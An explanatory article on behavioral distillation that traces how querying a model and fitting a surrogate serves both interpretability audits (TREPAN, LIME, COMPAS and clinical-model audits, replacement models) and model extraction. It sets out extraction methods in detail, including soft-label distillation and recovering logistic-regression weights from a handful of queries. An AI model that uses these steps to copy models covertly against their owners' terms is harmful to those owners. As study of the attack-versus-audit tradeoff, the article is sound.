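# Behavioral distillation as a way to explain AI models and a way to steal them

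## What it means to copy a model's behavior

Behavioral distillation is the training of one machine-learning model on the answers of another. The target model (often called the teacher or victim) gives the answers, and the surrogate, or student, learns to imitate them. AI companies use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Researchers and auditors who cannot inspect a model's internals fit a simpler surrogate that a person can read, and study that instead. Competitors use distillation to copy models they do not own. Copying a model through queries without the owner's permission is usually called extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of extracting abilities from its Claude models, but also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used training method.

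### The target and its interface

A model is treated here as a function that takes an input x, such as a loan application, a photograph or a question in English, and returns an output f(x). It computes the output through a long chain of arithmetic, which depends on numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. One of the targets in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) was an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the owner of an expensive model tends to keep them on its own servers and sell the model's answers.

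A query is one request to the target. The interface is everything a service lets a caller send and everything it returns, and it varies widely between services. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues list possible outputs from least to most detailed: the most likely label alone, that label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. For language models, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) also includes what the caller can set (a system prompt, sampling settings, sometimes the opening words of the reply) and what the provider does to the output before releasing it, such as filtering it or replacing a long chain of reasoning with a summary.

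The usual term for a model behind an interface, "black box", hides these differences. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, object that the term covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns the full input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. The caller sees no weights in either case, but a copier can learn far more from a gradient than from a label.

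### The loop that explanation and theft share

Someone chooses inputs, records the target's answers, fits a surrogate to the pairs, and compares the surrogate with the target on inputs not used in the fitting. If the agreement is too low, they repeat the process with more or better inputs.

A copier who has suitable data can send it to the target model as queries. Jagielski and colleagues used public photographs from the ImageNet collection, about 130,000 in one variant of their attack and 1.3 million in the other. A copier without such data can generate inputs at random or use the surrogate to choose them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) combined these methods in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They queried random points, fitted a surrogate, and chose the next batch of queries from points where the surrogate was least certain, since those lie near the border between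 one answer and another. Against simple linear classifiers that returned only labels, an average of 827 queries produced a surrogate that matched the target on over 99% of tested inputs. Against neural networks, the method gave little benefit over random inputs.

Two budgets limit how well someone can copy a model. The query budget is the number of requests they can send to the target, and the data budget is the number of distinct inputs they have to send. Libon and colleagues separate the two because good prompts are hard to produce, while queries cost money and run into the provider's quotas and monitoring. An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues illustrates how much the difference can matter. Their copier had 50,000 small unlabeled pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection and asked the target about only 250. A surrogate trained on those 250 answers alone classified 53% of test pictures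 correctly. With a training method that also used the remaining unlabeled pictures, it reached 88%, compared with 96% for the target. Counting queries would not have revealed this difference to the provider, because both methods used the same 250.

The fitting step is ordinary supervised learning, except that the target model supplies the labels instead of people. The target's labels can even work better. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same tenth of ImageNet, once with ImageNet's own labels and once with the target's scores. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 81.9% of test images after training on ImageNet's labels, and for 82.7% after training on the target's scores. The gain is small, but the copier achieved it without using ImageNet's labels.

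Tramèr and colleagues compared surrogates with their targets on two sets of inputs, one resembling the training data and one of 10,000 points drawn uniformly from all the inputs the target accepts. A surrogate can match its target well on the first set and badly on the second.

### Soft labels and temperature

The target's scores teach more than its labels because they also rank the wrong answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who gave distillation its name, built their training method on this observation. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a logit zᵢ for each class i and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

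qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. For example, given a photograph of a BMW, a target classifier with three classes might produce logits of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
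| Probability at T = 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |

A hard label would be just "BMW". The probabilities, or soft labels, also show that this car looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, with "garbage truck" about 55 times as probable as "carrot" at T = 1. Both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training, but raising the temperature makes them large enough to have an effect.

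The surrogate then learns by minimizing a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q₁)

Here p is the target's softened probabilities, q is the surrogate's probabilities at the same temperature, q₁ is the surrogate's probabilities at T = 1, and y is the correct answer. The cross-entropy H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ grows as the distribution b moves away from a. The weight λ is small, and a copier who does not know the correct answers sets it to zero. The gradients from the soft labels shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance between the two terms from changing with the temperature. After training, the surrogate runs at T = 1.

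Suppose one surrogate gives the BMW the same logits as the target, 10, 4 and 0, and a second gives it 10, 0 and 4, rating carrot as more likely than garbage truck. With the hard label, both have a loss of 0.0025, so training doesn't push the second surrogate to correct the order of the two wrong answers. With soft labels at T = 1, the second surrogate's loss is 0.01 higher than the first's. At T = 5 it is 0.09 higher, or 2.3 after multiplying by T².

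At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the logits themselves, provided that they average zero for each input. However, when Hinton and colleagues shrank the surrogate to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, probably because such a small network does better when it ignores the least likely classes. A copier who receives full-precision probabilities can compute the same softened probabilities without the provider's help, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one.

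Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one number, its overall bias against that class. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the large network's scores on other digits. An owner who blocks a model's answers on one topic may therefore still reveal some of what it learned about that topic through its answers on related ones, at least if the interface returns full scores.

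Most language models on the market return text, written in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token of the target's reply serves as a hard label. The surrogate's loss is the sum, over the reply, of −log of the probability it gave each token. Libon and colleagues describe this as the typical form of distillation for language models. They single out reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward its answer, as an especially rich signal, because the surrogate also learns how to break a problem down. The word "distillation" has broadened accordingly. *The distillation panic*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, contrasts the technical teacher–student sense with the colloquial one, which covers any use of a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that people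 now stretch the word to cases where the stronger model only grades the weaker one's attempts.

### One technique, two uses

Explaining models was an early use of copying their behavior. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions about the input that ends in an answer. For each branch of the tree, TREPAN makes up inputs that would reach it, has the network classify them, and considers at least 1,000 real and invented cases before choosing a question. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions to keep them readable. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases, the extracted tree in 81.8%, and a tree that a standard algorithm grew from the records alone in 71.0%. The extracted tree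 agreed with the network in 94.1% of cases. The method needed only the network's answers, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it would work on other opaque systems too.

Hinton and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed to run a model. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could learn what a large group of models had learned, and distillation generalized their technique. In speech recognition, a single model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and a group of ten models classified 61.1% correctly. A distilled model the same size as the single model reached 60.8%.

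A year later, Tramèr and colleagues applied the loop to commercial prediction services. They set up their own models on Amazon's and BigML's platforms as targets. With between 650 and 4,013 queries, they obtained copies that agreed with the targets on every input they tested, in Amazon's case by solving equations for the weights. At the time, Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand queries to use another customer's model. At that minimum rate, the largest of these attacks would have cost about two dollars. In reviewing earlier work, Tramèr and colleagues cite Craven and Shavlik's trees and Hinton's distillation as benign uses of extraction in which the surrogate is a different type of model from the target.

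Interpretability researchers then adopted the name "model extraction" as well. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used it for a method that fits a decision tree to a target by sampling new inputs. The method requires only the ability to run the target on chosen inputs and observe the outputs, the same access that the attackers of 2016 had. Bastani, Kim and Bastani's workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), aims for a close copy of the target f because "a better approximation of f is a better interpretation of f", even where f itself performs poorly. *Robust Privacy* (2026) presents extraction as a later adaptation of distillation. That is a fair account of copying deep networks, but Craven and Shavlik queried a network and fitted a model to its answers almost twenty years before distillation was named.

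### What counts as a good copy

Whether a surrogate is good depends on what its builder wants from it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish goals that differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest goal is accuracy, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the correct answer. A copier who wants a working product needs only accuracy and has no reason to reproduce the target's mistakes. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. It is always measured over a chosen range of inputs, and for free text the evaluator must first decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

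A surrogate can be as accurate as its target and still often disagree with it. Suppose that each answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, but the target errs on questions 1 to 10 and the surrogate on questions 11 to 20. They disagree on those 20 questions, so fidelity, the share of questions on which they agree, is only 80%. If they had erred on the same ten questions, fidelity would have been 100% with the same accuracy. If their errors were independent, fidelity would be expected to be about 82%. A competitor could sell the surrogate with 80% fidelity as readily as the one with 100%. But it would mislead an auditor who wants to know where the target goes wrong, because it is right on every question the target gets wrong and wrong on ten that the target gets right.

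Functional equivalence means 100% fidelity on every possible input, including inputs nobody would send. Jagielski and colleagues prove that achieving it can take an infeasible number of queries, even with access to the logits. They construct small networks that return zero almost everywhere and something else in one tiny region, which a copier can find only by trying inputs. For such a network with 30 hidden units and inputs that take 256 values each, as pixels do, this takes on the order of 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, queries. These networks are artificial, and Jagielski and colleagues did achieve functional equivalence on real networks with one hidden layer when the interface returned logits to double precision. Their attack computes the weights directly instead of training a surrogate.

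Parameter recovery, in the strict sense of obtaining the target's exact parameters, is impossible from answers alone for most neural networks. For example, one unit might multiply its input by 2, replace negative results with zero, and then multiply by 3. A unit that does the same with 4 and 1.5 behaves identically, so the two cannot be distinguished by querying them. A copier can recover at most one of the many networks that behave like the target. For a simple model such as logistic regression, only one set of weights produces the target's behavior, so the weights can be recovered from the answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) divides attacks on language models along related lines, into those that copy general ability, those that copy one chosen ability, and those that recover parameters or architecture.

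Training a copy to high fidelity is hard even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, by training copies with the target's exact setup and varying only the random elements of training. The models agreed on about 93% of ordinary test pictures, 67% of pictures altered to mislead the target, and 60% of random noise images. Also fixing the random starting point and the order of the data raised agreement on noise only to 66%. This is one small data set, and the exact numbers will not carry over to other models. But anyone reading a fidelity figure in an audit or a lawsuit needs to know which inputs it was measured on.

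Jagielski and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of attacker. A thief wants the model's ability, so an accurate copy is enough. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to prepare another attack, such as finding inputs that will fool the target or testing whether a certain person's record was in its training data. This copy has to share the target's peculiarities. The auditor's needs are much closer to those of the reconnaissance attacker than to the thief's.

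### Where explanation ends and theft begins

Copying a model's behavior differs from taking its weights. Someone who breaks into a server and downloads the weights has the model itself, including behavior that no one has yet observed. Sokhansanj stresses that a distiller downloads nothing and that the model remains a black box to them. They have to pay to train new weights, often in a network of a different size or design, and they get whatever part of the behavior their queries covered. Computer security can protect the weights, but a service that answers questions reveals some of the model's behavior with every answer.

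The obvious test for whether copying a model's behavior is theft is whether the owner permitted it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls distillation authorized when it happens inside a company or under a permissive open-source license, and associates adversarial distillation with covert access and broken terms of use. It adds that the common attack methods all have benign uses too, which makes detection difficult. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) observes that many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US policy institute IAPS, draws the line at intent to extract capabilities in violation of such terms. A weakness of this test is that the owner decides what is permitted. A researcher who fits a surrogate to a lender's credit model to look for discrimination, without asking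 the lender, is carrying out an extraction, but few people would call it theft.

Size helps distinguish a copy made to explain a model from one made to steal it, because a surrogate that a person can read is usually too small to do the target's work. A decision tree of 15 questions, for example, will not replace a language model. Size is a less useful guide when the target is simple. On voting records from the US Congress, Craven and Shavlik's network was 92.2% accurate and the readable tree was 90.8% accurate, so anyone given the tree as an explanation also had a fair substitute for the network.

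The range of inputs on which a surrogate must match the model depends on its purpose. An explanation of one refused loan has to hold only for applicants similar to the one refused, while a competitor needs the surrogate to work on whatever inputs customers will give it. But an auditor looking for rare faults may need a range as wide as the competitor's.

People can use the same surrogate to correct the target, to avoid paying for it, or, if the target is a fraud filter, to get past it. The owner cannot tell which use someone intends when the model answers their queries. Withholding explanations is not an easy solution because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, explanations are useful because they reveal structure beyond the prediction, and attackers exploit that same structure. The owner, or a regulator who judges the owner's choice, therefore has to decide in advance how much a model may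 reveal, and to whom, so that an auditor can build a surrogate faithful enough to expose the target's faults but a competitor cannot build one good enough to replace it. How far is that possible?

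## Building a surrogate to explain a model

To explain a model with a surrogate, an auditor has to fix a question, choose a kind of model that people can read, run the loop of querying, fitting and comparing, and then check the explanation against the target itself. TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues can send the target as many queries as they need. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) assumed that an auditor can send none. They audited risk scores using tables that listed people, their scores, and what happened to them afterwards.

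### The question and the form of the surrogate

Craven and Shavlik wanted to describe everything a network had learned, and Bastani and colleagues wanted to help data scientists find a model's faults, so both chose decision trees that cover all inputs. TREPAN's trees may contain questions such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?", each of which replaces several ordinary questions. This makes the trees shorter, but each question takes longer to read. On a set of DNA sequences, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions containing 36 conditions in total. A standard algorithm that learned from the sequences without the network used 155 questions.

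Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether a risk score weighs features such as age or race differently than real outcomes justify. For this they needed two models that they could compare piece by piece, which is difficult with trees, so they used an additive model:

score = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to the score at each of its values, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Tan and colleagues fitted one such model to the scores and another to the outcomes, for example whether a borrower defaulted. Subtracting the outcome model's age curve from the score model's shows the ages at which the score model assigns more risk than the outcome model does.

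### Where to sample

A decision tree trained on a fixed set of records has fewer to learn from at each deeper level, because every question divides those that remain. An auditor who can query the target model can generate more examples and label them with the model's answers. TREPAN generates inputs for a branch by drawing a random value for each feature, according to how common the values are in the training data. To choose which branch to extend, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, and picks the highest score. A branch that 30% of inputs reach, with 80% fidelity, scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. One that 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so TREPAN extends the first.

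Drawing each feature separately can produce inputs that nobody would send, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. Bastani and colleagues instead describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and sample from those, which keeps some of the links between features. They sample only from the part of each cluster inside the branch. An older method samples from the whole distribution and discards inputs that fall outside the branch, so it has few samples left for the deeper questions.

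Chance still affects the result. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, using 20,000 samples for each question, pairs of trees shared an average of 67% of their questions, compared with 25% for the older method. Two auditors could therefore use the newer method on the same model and get noticeably different trees.

Tan and colleagues had to use the inputs they were given. One of their targets was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They got their COMPAS data from the news organization ProPublica, which had obtained records of fewer than 7,000 people from a Florida county.

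### Fidelity on fresh inputs

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets of 303 to 20,000 records. The trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions and matched their networks' answers on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Bastani and colleagues used the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike plain agreement, is low for a surrogate that always returns the more common answer. On a breast cancer data set of 569 records, their tree scored 0.957 against a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many trees), and a standard tree algorithm scored 0.945. The gap was wider, 0.900 to 0.818, against a forest for prostate cancer with only 97 records, probably because extra samples help most when data are scarce.

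Tan and colleagues measured the typical error (root mean squared error) in points of the original score. They also fitted random forests, which are hard to read, to see how much fidelity they lost by using a readable model.

| Risk score | Scale | Error of additive surrogate | Error of random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lending Club, an online lender | 2–36 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
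| Chicago Police, risk of involvement in a shooting | 0–500 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-Frisk, risk of carrying a weapon | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Readable surrogates were almost as accurate as more complex ones, except on the Chicago score. The error on COMPAS is large for a ten-point scale, and a more complex surrogate did not reduce it. More records of the same kind would not have helped much either, since training on only 1,000 people raised the error just to 2.1.

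Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from ProPublica's records, so they tested whether the surrogate and the outcome model tended to make errors on the same people. This should happen if the target relies on a missing feature that also predicts the outcome. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The COMPAS correlation is weak, but it fits with the surrogate's poor fidelity.

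### Checking the explanation against the target

If the auditor already knows part of how a model works, the surrogate should reproduce that part. The Stop-and-Frisk score is a published formula that gives 3 points for one circumstance of a police stop and 1 point each for two others. A surrogate built from 126,457 stops with 40 features recovered those three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The Chicago police had named eight features that their score used and eight that it did not, including race and sex. The surrogate for that score had all sixteen as inputs and gave no importance to the eight unused ones.

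Bastani and colleagues tested their explanation by checking its answers to specific questions against the target model. The target was a random forest for diabetes, built from the records of 578 patients with 384 features, and they explained it with a tree of 31 nodes. They had 46 graduate students answer questions using the tree or a rule list produced by a rival method. They then estimated the true answers by sampling the forest. The tree led to the right answer on all four questions they could check this way, and the rule list on three. The tree was also easier to use, although it was larger. When asked which patients a certain rule applied to, 91% of the students answered correctly using the tree and 65% using the list.

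The tree also exposed a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk for diabetes. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and may have received advice on diabetes as well. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data, so the tree had not introduced it. A hospital that used the forest to decide whom to help could have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it.

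### Readability against fidelity

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 invented loan applications to a lender's model and fits two trees to the answers. The small tree has three leaves. It refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and approves the rest. The larger tree adds one question to each of these leaves, about time in the current job, income or savings, and so has six. The auditor then compares both with the target on 1,000 fresh applications:

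| Applicants | Number | Target approves | Small tree | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debt, over a year in job | 460 | 455 | approve | approve |
| No missed payment, low debt, under a year in job | 40 | 15 | approve | refuse |
| No missed payment, high debt, high income | 60 | 45 | refuse | approve |
| No missed payment, high debt, lower income | 140 | 5 | refuse | refuse |
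| Missed payment, large savings | 50 | 35 | refuse | approve |
| Missed payment, small savings | 250 | 5 | refuse | refuse |

The small tree agrees with the target on 880 applications, a fidelity of 88%, and the larger one on 940, or 94%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the choice as minimizing a sum, which for trees could be

(1 − fidelity) + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the loss of fidelity that the auditor would accept to save one leaf. The two trees tie at λ = 0.02. An auditor who finds an extra leaf worth reading for less than two percentage points of fidelity should take the larger tree.

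The right choice also depends on the question. If the auditor wants to know whether the lender is more lenient with high-income applicants, the small tree is useless despite its 88%, because it does not use income. The target approves 75% of heavily indebted applicants with high incomes and under 4% of other heavily indebted applicants.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows the same tension at a realistic size. Using only queries, a language model built surrogates of 32 clinical prediction models, 24 of which had planted flaws. Its surrogates differed from the targets by 0.126 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. At a risk near 50%, those differences are about 3 and 5 percentage points. But the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. Few doctors could follow formulas of either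 length, and one with 128 terms explains very little until someone summarizes it.

### Explaining one decision at a time

All these surrogates are global, meaning that they try to match the target everywhere. A local surrogate has to match it only near one input. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. To explain why a classifier put a document in a certain category, LIME deletes words at random, many times over, and records the target's probability for each altered version. It then fits a linear model g to these probabilities by minimizing

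Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the target, z is an altered version of the document x, and D is the distance between them. A version at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37 and a version at twice that distance gets 0.02, so distant versions hardly count. Limiting the number of words the surrogate g can use keeps it readable. LIME doesn't need access to the target's internal weights, but it does need the target's output on many altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a single prediction of a random forest.

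"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right 94% of the time on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism. Measuring accuracy on similar data could not have revealed this reliance.

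In the loan example, a local surrogate for a heavily indebted applicant would put weight on income, and one for an applicant with a missed payment would put weight on savings. Each is short and locally correct, but neither describes the lender's policy, and someone reviewing the whole model would have to read many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear model may fail even locally if the target bends sharply near the input, and they propose reporting local fidelity with each explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated that the sampling adds further uncertainty.

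### Surrogates of language models

No readable formula could match a language model on everything people ask it, so auditors fit surrogates to its answers on a narrow question. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, studied GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from 2023 and 2024. They invented 20,000 patients, asked each model to estimate the patients' kidney function from age, sex, race and a blood test, and fitted the usual clinical formula to the answers.

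An older version of that formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that doctors have since rejected. The factor was 1.153 in the surrogate of GPT-4, 1.227 in Claude's, and 1.008 in Gemini's. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay diagnosis. The method needed only the numbers in the models' replies, not the models' weights. Han and colleagues warn that a surrogate without such a factor would not prove a model unbiased, since the auditor may have chosen the wrong inputs or formula.

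Some researchers study an open model in place of a closed one without training it on the closed model's answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether this is reliable, using eleven models and a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared how strongly each model favored "yes", then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much that preference changed. For the typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences accounted for only 45%, so models that give similar answers often rely on different parts of the text. The test needs token probabilities, so the study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces do not return them.

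Other surrogates imitate the target's internal activity, which does require access to its weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic, called a replacement model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes it. Single neurons are difficult to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of these blocks from a large set of "features", with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. Many features match a concept that a person can name. The replacement model uses these features in place of the neurons and keeps the original attention parts.

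Researchers trained up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured fidelity on a smaller, 18-layer model, whose best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding easy tokens where the original was over 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used a different set of prompts, so the two figures do not show that the newer replacement is better.

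To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features miss and hold the attention fixed, so the surrogate's output matches the model's exactly. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The resulting graph shows features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group activating others that stand for their first letters, which together favor "DAG". The exact match is limited evidence that the features explain the model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the correction terms absorb everything the features fail to capture, and that nobody has interpreted those terms. The better test is to change a feature's activity inside the original model and see whether the rest responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that it generally did, with some deviations. Their graphs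 are also large. Even after they remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on surrogates. An explanation that matched the target perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. With 90% fidelity, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a defendant cannot tell whether theirs is.

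Perfect fidelity is possible for some complex models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be converted into a single tree that behaves identically. But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read, so this is a weak defense of surrogates. A stronger one is that someone with query access can find out where the surrogate fails. The loan auditor can send any application to the target and check whether the tree gives the same answer.

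Rudin's more serious argument is about a model's reasons, which that check doesn't cover. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states the usual assumption that one can interpret a surrogate in place of the target if the two are similar enough. Rudin objects that a surrogate can give the same answers using different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But COMPAS may not use race at all. Criminal history and age correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate can attribute their effect on the scores to race.

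Tan and colleagues' audit of COMPAS has the same problem. Their surrogate gave Black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes warranted. But their test suggests that the data lacks some features, and race may partly stand in for them. They include race on purpose, to see whether a score treats groups differently even if race is not among its inputs. That is a fair question about the scores, but answering it cannot settle how COMPAS computes them. Rudin would call the result a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

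Query access largely removes this problem, because the auditor can change one feature and hold the others fixed. Han and colleagues assigned race to their invented patients at random, so the factor of 1.227 cannot come from a correlation between race and the blood test. The worry remains for replacement models. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, describes a toy model that works in several steps. The kind of replacement that Ameisen and colleagues use reproduced the toy model's behavior but showed the computation as a single step. The penalty that keeps features few and readable encouraged this.

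Rudin recommends using readable models from the start. She reports that three rules about age, sex and past offenses predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests banning opaque models from high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. Her argument is convincing for tables of well-defined features. For other tasks, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) notes that readable models tend to be less accurate than deep networks, and there is no readable substitute for a language model. An outside auditor also usually has no say in which model the owner uses.

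### When the explanation is nearly the whole model

Han and colleagues also fitted a 20-input formula to GPT-4's estimates of heart-disease risk. On records of 357,113 people in Britain, the formula ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical tool, and it ran at least 900 times faster than GPT-4. A competitor could use the formula to copy that one skill, but none of GPT-4's others. Replacement models are no use to a thief, since anyone who can build one already has the original model's weights.

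The models that lenders, courts and hospitals use are often much simpler. The surrogate built for the Stop-and-Frisk score was identical to the score. In the audit of 32 clinical models, the language model's formulas accounted for at least 92% of the variation in every target's log-odds. Rudin observes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, and that publishing it would reveal a trade secret. Oksuz and colleagues treat a published global surrogate as a disclosure in itself, which query limits cannot control once it is released. Anyone who reads the six-leaf loan tree can reproduce 94% of the lender's decisions without sending a query.

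## Measuring what each kind of explanation gives away

The six-leaf tree describes the lender's whole policy. Most explanations that a service returns concern a single decision. They list the features that counted for or against an applicant, for example, or describe a similar applicant whom the lender would have approved. A copier can train a surrogate on these explanations as well as on the decisions themselves. To isolate what the explanations add, Oksuz and colleagues propose comparing the same copier with and without them:

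Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is a measure of success such as fidelity, A is the copier's method, o is the target's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the copier already knows, and Q is the query budget. The difference Δ is the marginal leakage of the explanation. Suppose 500 queries produce a surrogate with 90% fidelity if the answers come with explanations and 84% fidelity if they don't. The marginal leakage is then 6 percentage points. One can also hold the fidelity constant and count how many fewer queries the copier needs with explanations.

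The two sides of the comparison must differ only in the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies also changed the choice of queries, the training method or the surrogate's architecture, so part of the improvement those studies report may not come from the explanations. The leakage also depends on K and Q, so an explanation can be valuable to one copier and worthless to another.

### Linear models

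For a linear model, the leakage follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression with two inputs, income x₁ and debt x₂, both on a scale where 0 is the average applicant. The probability of approval, p, satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone can compute from p. Each probability that the lender returns therefore gives the copier one linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b, and three queries are enough:

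| Income x₁ | Debt x₂ | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5744 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1545 | −1.7 |

The average applicant's log-odds equal b, so b = −0.5. An extra unit of income raises the log-odds by 0.8, so w₁ = 0.8, and an extra unit of debt lowers them by 1.2, so w₂ = −1.2. Any three applicants would work if they don't lie on one line. Recovering a model with d features takes d + 1 queries.

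Tramèr and colleagues used this method, equation solving, on logistic regressions trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every surrogate agreed with its target on all tested inputs. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on the training data, so a model trained on a million records is as easy to copy as one trained on a hundred. For a neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, the surrogate matched the target on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. Copying multiclass regressions and neural networks took up to 100 times as many queries when the target returned only labels.

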